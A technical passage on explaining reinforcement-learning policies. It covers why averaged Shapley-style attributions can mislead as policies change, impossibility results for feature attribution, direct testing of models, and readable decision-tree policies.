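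Averaging can fail for the expected return even with shared background data. From the second junction, the careful version's return is 9 and the careless version's is 0, for an average of 4.5. The mixed vehicle's return is 8.2, because it soon tosses the coin the right way and escapes the loop. The average of 4.5 is the expected return of a vehicle that picks one version at the start of the trip and keeps it.

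A policy that changes over time isn't quite like the mixed vehicle either. If the vehicle makes 1,000 decisions as the careful version and then 1,000 as the careless one, it turns wrong on 58 per cent of its logged visits to the second junction, not 45 per cent, because the careless version contributes more of those visits.

Even a correct average may describe a policy the agent never followed. The rock-paper-scissors agent that cycles through three policies sees each of its opponent's moves equally often at every stage, so the three policies share a state distribution. Its average credit of zero is correct for a player who picks moves at random. But an opponent who knew the agent's current stage could be sure of winning every round, which is impossible against a random player. A better explanation would give the credits for each of the three policies and the stage when each applies.

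With a regular cycle like this one, the average at least settles, and after 100 stages it is within 0.007 of zero. If the policy drifts, the average lags behind the current credit. For example, if a credit has risen steadily from 0 to 0.4, its average is 0.2, which was correct only halfway through the rise.

Some averages never settle. Suppose a credit alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Its average keeps swinging between about −0.17 and 0.17. Learning can produce cycles of this kind. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a game in which play goes through ever-longer cycles when each player responds to the other's average past play.

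An average over separate training runs has a clearer meaning. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. They treat faithfulness as a requirement for the first and stability as a requirement for the second. To rank two features by their average credits, they recommend at least

$$M = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

independently trained models, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average credits and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap between models. For a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives 17 models, with about a 5 per cent chance of getting the order wrong if the variation is normal.

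Successive checkpoints from one run are much less useful than independent models because they resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.99 and fades steadily with distance, about 3,400 checkpoints carry as much information as 17 independent models. The policy may well drift while the analyst collects them.

### Problems that remain when the policy is fixed

Even if the policy does settle and an analyst computes its attribution without error, the attribution can be useless for some common questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for questions about how the output would change if one feature changed a little, such as whether a vehicle would have braked less if the gap ahead had been slightly longer.

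Their theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and complete, meaning that they satisfy the efficiency axiom. Linearity here differs from SVERL's axiom about mixed policies. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method bases each feature's credit only on that feature's own function. SHAP in its usual form and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

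The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the background data include values outside the small range the question is about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Standard neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

A policy with one input illustrates the proof. If the only input is the gap to the car in front, its SHAP credit is the braking probability at the current gap minus the average braking probability over the background data. Suppose two policies both brake with probability 0.5 at a gap of 20 metres and 0.3 on average. The gap gets a credit of 0.2 under both. But a slightly longer gap could make one policy brake less and the other more, because their behaviour at other distances can be chosen to make the averages match. Two policies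 can also behave identically near 20 metres, braking with probability 0.5 at that gap, and get credits of 0.2 and −0.2 because their averages are 0.3 and 0.7.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that such attributions can be no better than random guessing, which has a precise meaning here. Imagine a test that uses only the credit to decide whether a policy brakes less or more as the gap grows. Its specificity is the probability of a correct answer for policies that brake less, and its sensitivity is the same for policies that brake more, each measured for the worst case in the class. The theorem states that

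$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the credit already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every policy in the class. It doesn't imply that the credits are random, or that people who use them will be wrong half the time about the networks that training produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better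 on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were all supervised models, so the size of the problem for trained agents is unknown.

Neither random actions nor continued training plays any part in the theorem. It applies to a deterministic policy whose weights will never change again.

SVERL's conditional fill-in can give credit to a feature that the network ignores, so it is not linear in this sense and the theorem doesn't cover it. But its credits can't show how a network would respond to a new sign either.

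Gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change to one feature, which Shapley values may not do at all. But a tiny change in the policy can alter gradients without limit, whereas Shapley values hold for a guaranteed minimum time as the policy changes.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, even for fixed functions, exact Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. For example, suppose a robot applies a torque of 1 whenever a warning light is on. When the light is off, the torque is 4 if a switch is off and 0 if the switch is on. The light and the switch are each on half the time, independently. When both are on, the light alone determines the torque, but its Shapley value is 0 and the switch's is −0.5.

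### Choosing the question first

Those credits correctly answer a different question, which is how much the expected torque changes when someone learns the state of the light or the switch. The expected torque is 1.5 when neither state is known and 0.5 when only the switch is known to be on. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanation methods to statistics such as the mean, which summarise data without answering every question about it. It recommends that papers state the specific question a method answers.

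Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task first and then testing the model directly. For example, a single run of the network on a sign that reads "left, 10 miles" shows whether the vehicle follows the arrow or the distance.

Some questions need more runs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that tries $n$ random values, never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability at least

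$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The result no longer applies once the policy changes, but five runs are few enough to repeat after every update.

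The limit $L$ makes this direct test work, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that it isn't enough to make SHAP or integrated gradients work. A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), examines which limits would help. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. What an explanation can rule out depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

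If the recipient knows that a model is linear, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the model might also contain tiny ripples, like those in the earlier example $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the gradient at that point gives no reliable information about other inputs. Similarly, SHAP values become informative for decision trees only once their depth is limited. Günther and colleagues prove that collecting more explanations doesn't help if the possible models remain too complex.

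This standard is strict because an explanation must rule out a behaviour with certainty. Trained networks may rarely take the shapes that the proofs rely on, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They still consider uninformative explanations useful for debugging and exploring data, but not for high-stakes decisions that need reliable conclusions.

A limit on how quickly the slope can change makes gradients informative. Suppose the slope of the braking probability is −0.02 per metre at a gap of 20 metres and can't change by more than 0.001 with each further metre. Lengthening the gap by 5 metres then lowers the probability by 0.1, give or take 0.0125.

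The same kind of limit gives gradients a guaranteed lifetime. If an update changes the output by at most $e$ everywhere, and the slope can't change by more than $\beta$ per unit of the feature before or after the update, then the slope at any point away from the edge of the feature's range moves by at most

$$2\sqrt{e\beta}.$$

With $e$ and $\beta$ both equal to 0.001, this is 0.002, a tenth of the slope in the example.

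### Policies simple enough to read

If explanations are reliable only for simple functions, a developer can train a simple policy. A decision tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, each with its own action probabilities. A person can read all of them, even if the agent draws its actions at random. If the tree keeps learning, comparing its old and new versions shows exactly what changed. An update could still rearrange the whole tree, but the new tree would be just as readable.

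The tree has to be the policy that runs, because a simple copy of a neural network can behave differently from the original, as Qian and colleagues' copies did on LunarLander. One of those copies outscored the network, so a simple policy doesn't necessarily perform worse. Researchers have to test whether a simple policy can match a network on each harder task, such as driving from camera images.

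A compromise is a self-attributing network, which calculates contributions from parts of the input as a step towards its output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes one that learns which features to group together. To justify grouping, it proves that crediting each feature separately fails even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It contrasts this result with a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as being about highly complex models. That description is too narrow, because the theorem's proof needs only simple piecewise linear functions.

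Adding up contributions doesn't make a network simple, however. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative even for a sum of one-feature functions if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly here, but that contribution could be completely different if the feature's value changed slightly. The functions also have to be simple, or the reader has to see each one in full.

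Even a fully readable policy leaves some questions unanswered. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* gives the example of whether a model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in deployment, which nobody can determine by inspecting the model alone. Similarly, a readable braking rule doesn't show how often a vehicle will crash, because that also depends on the traffic it meets.
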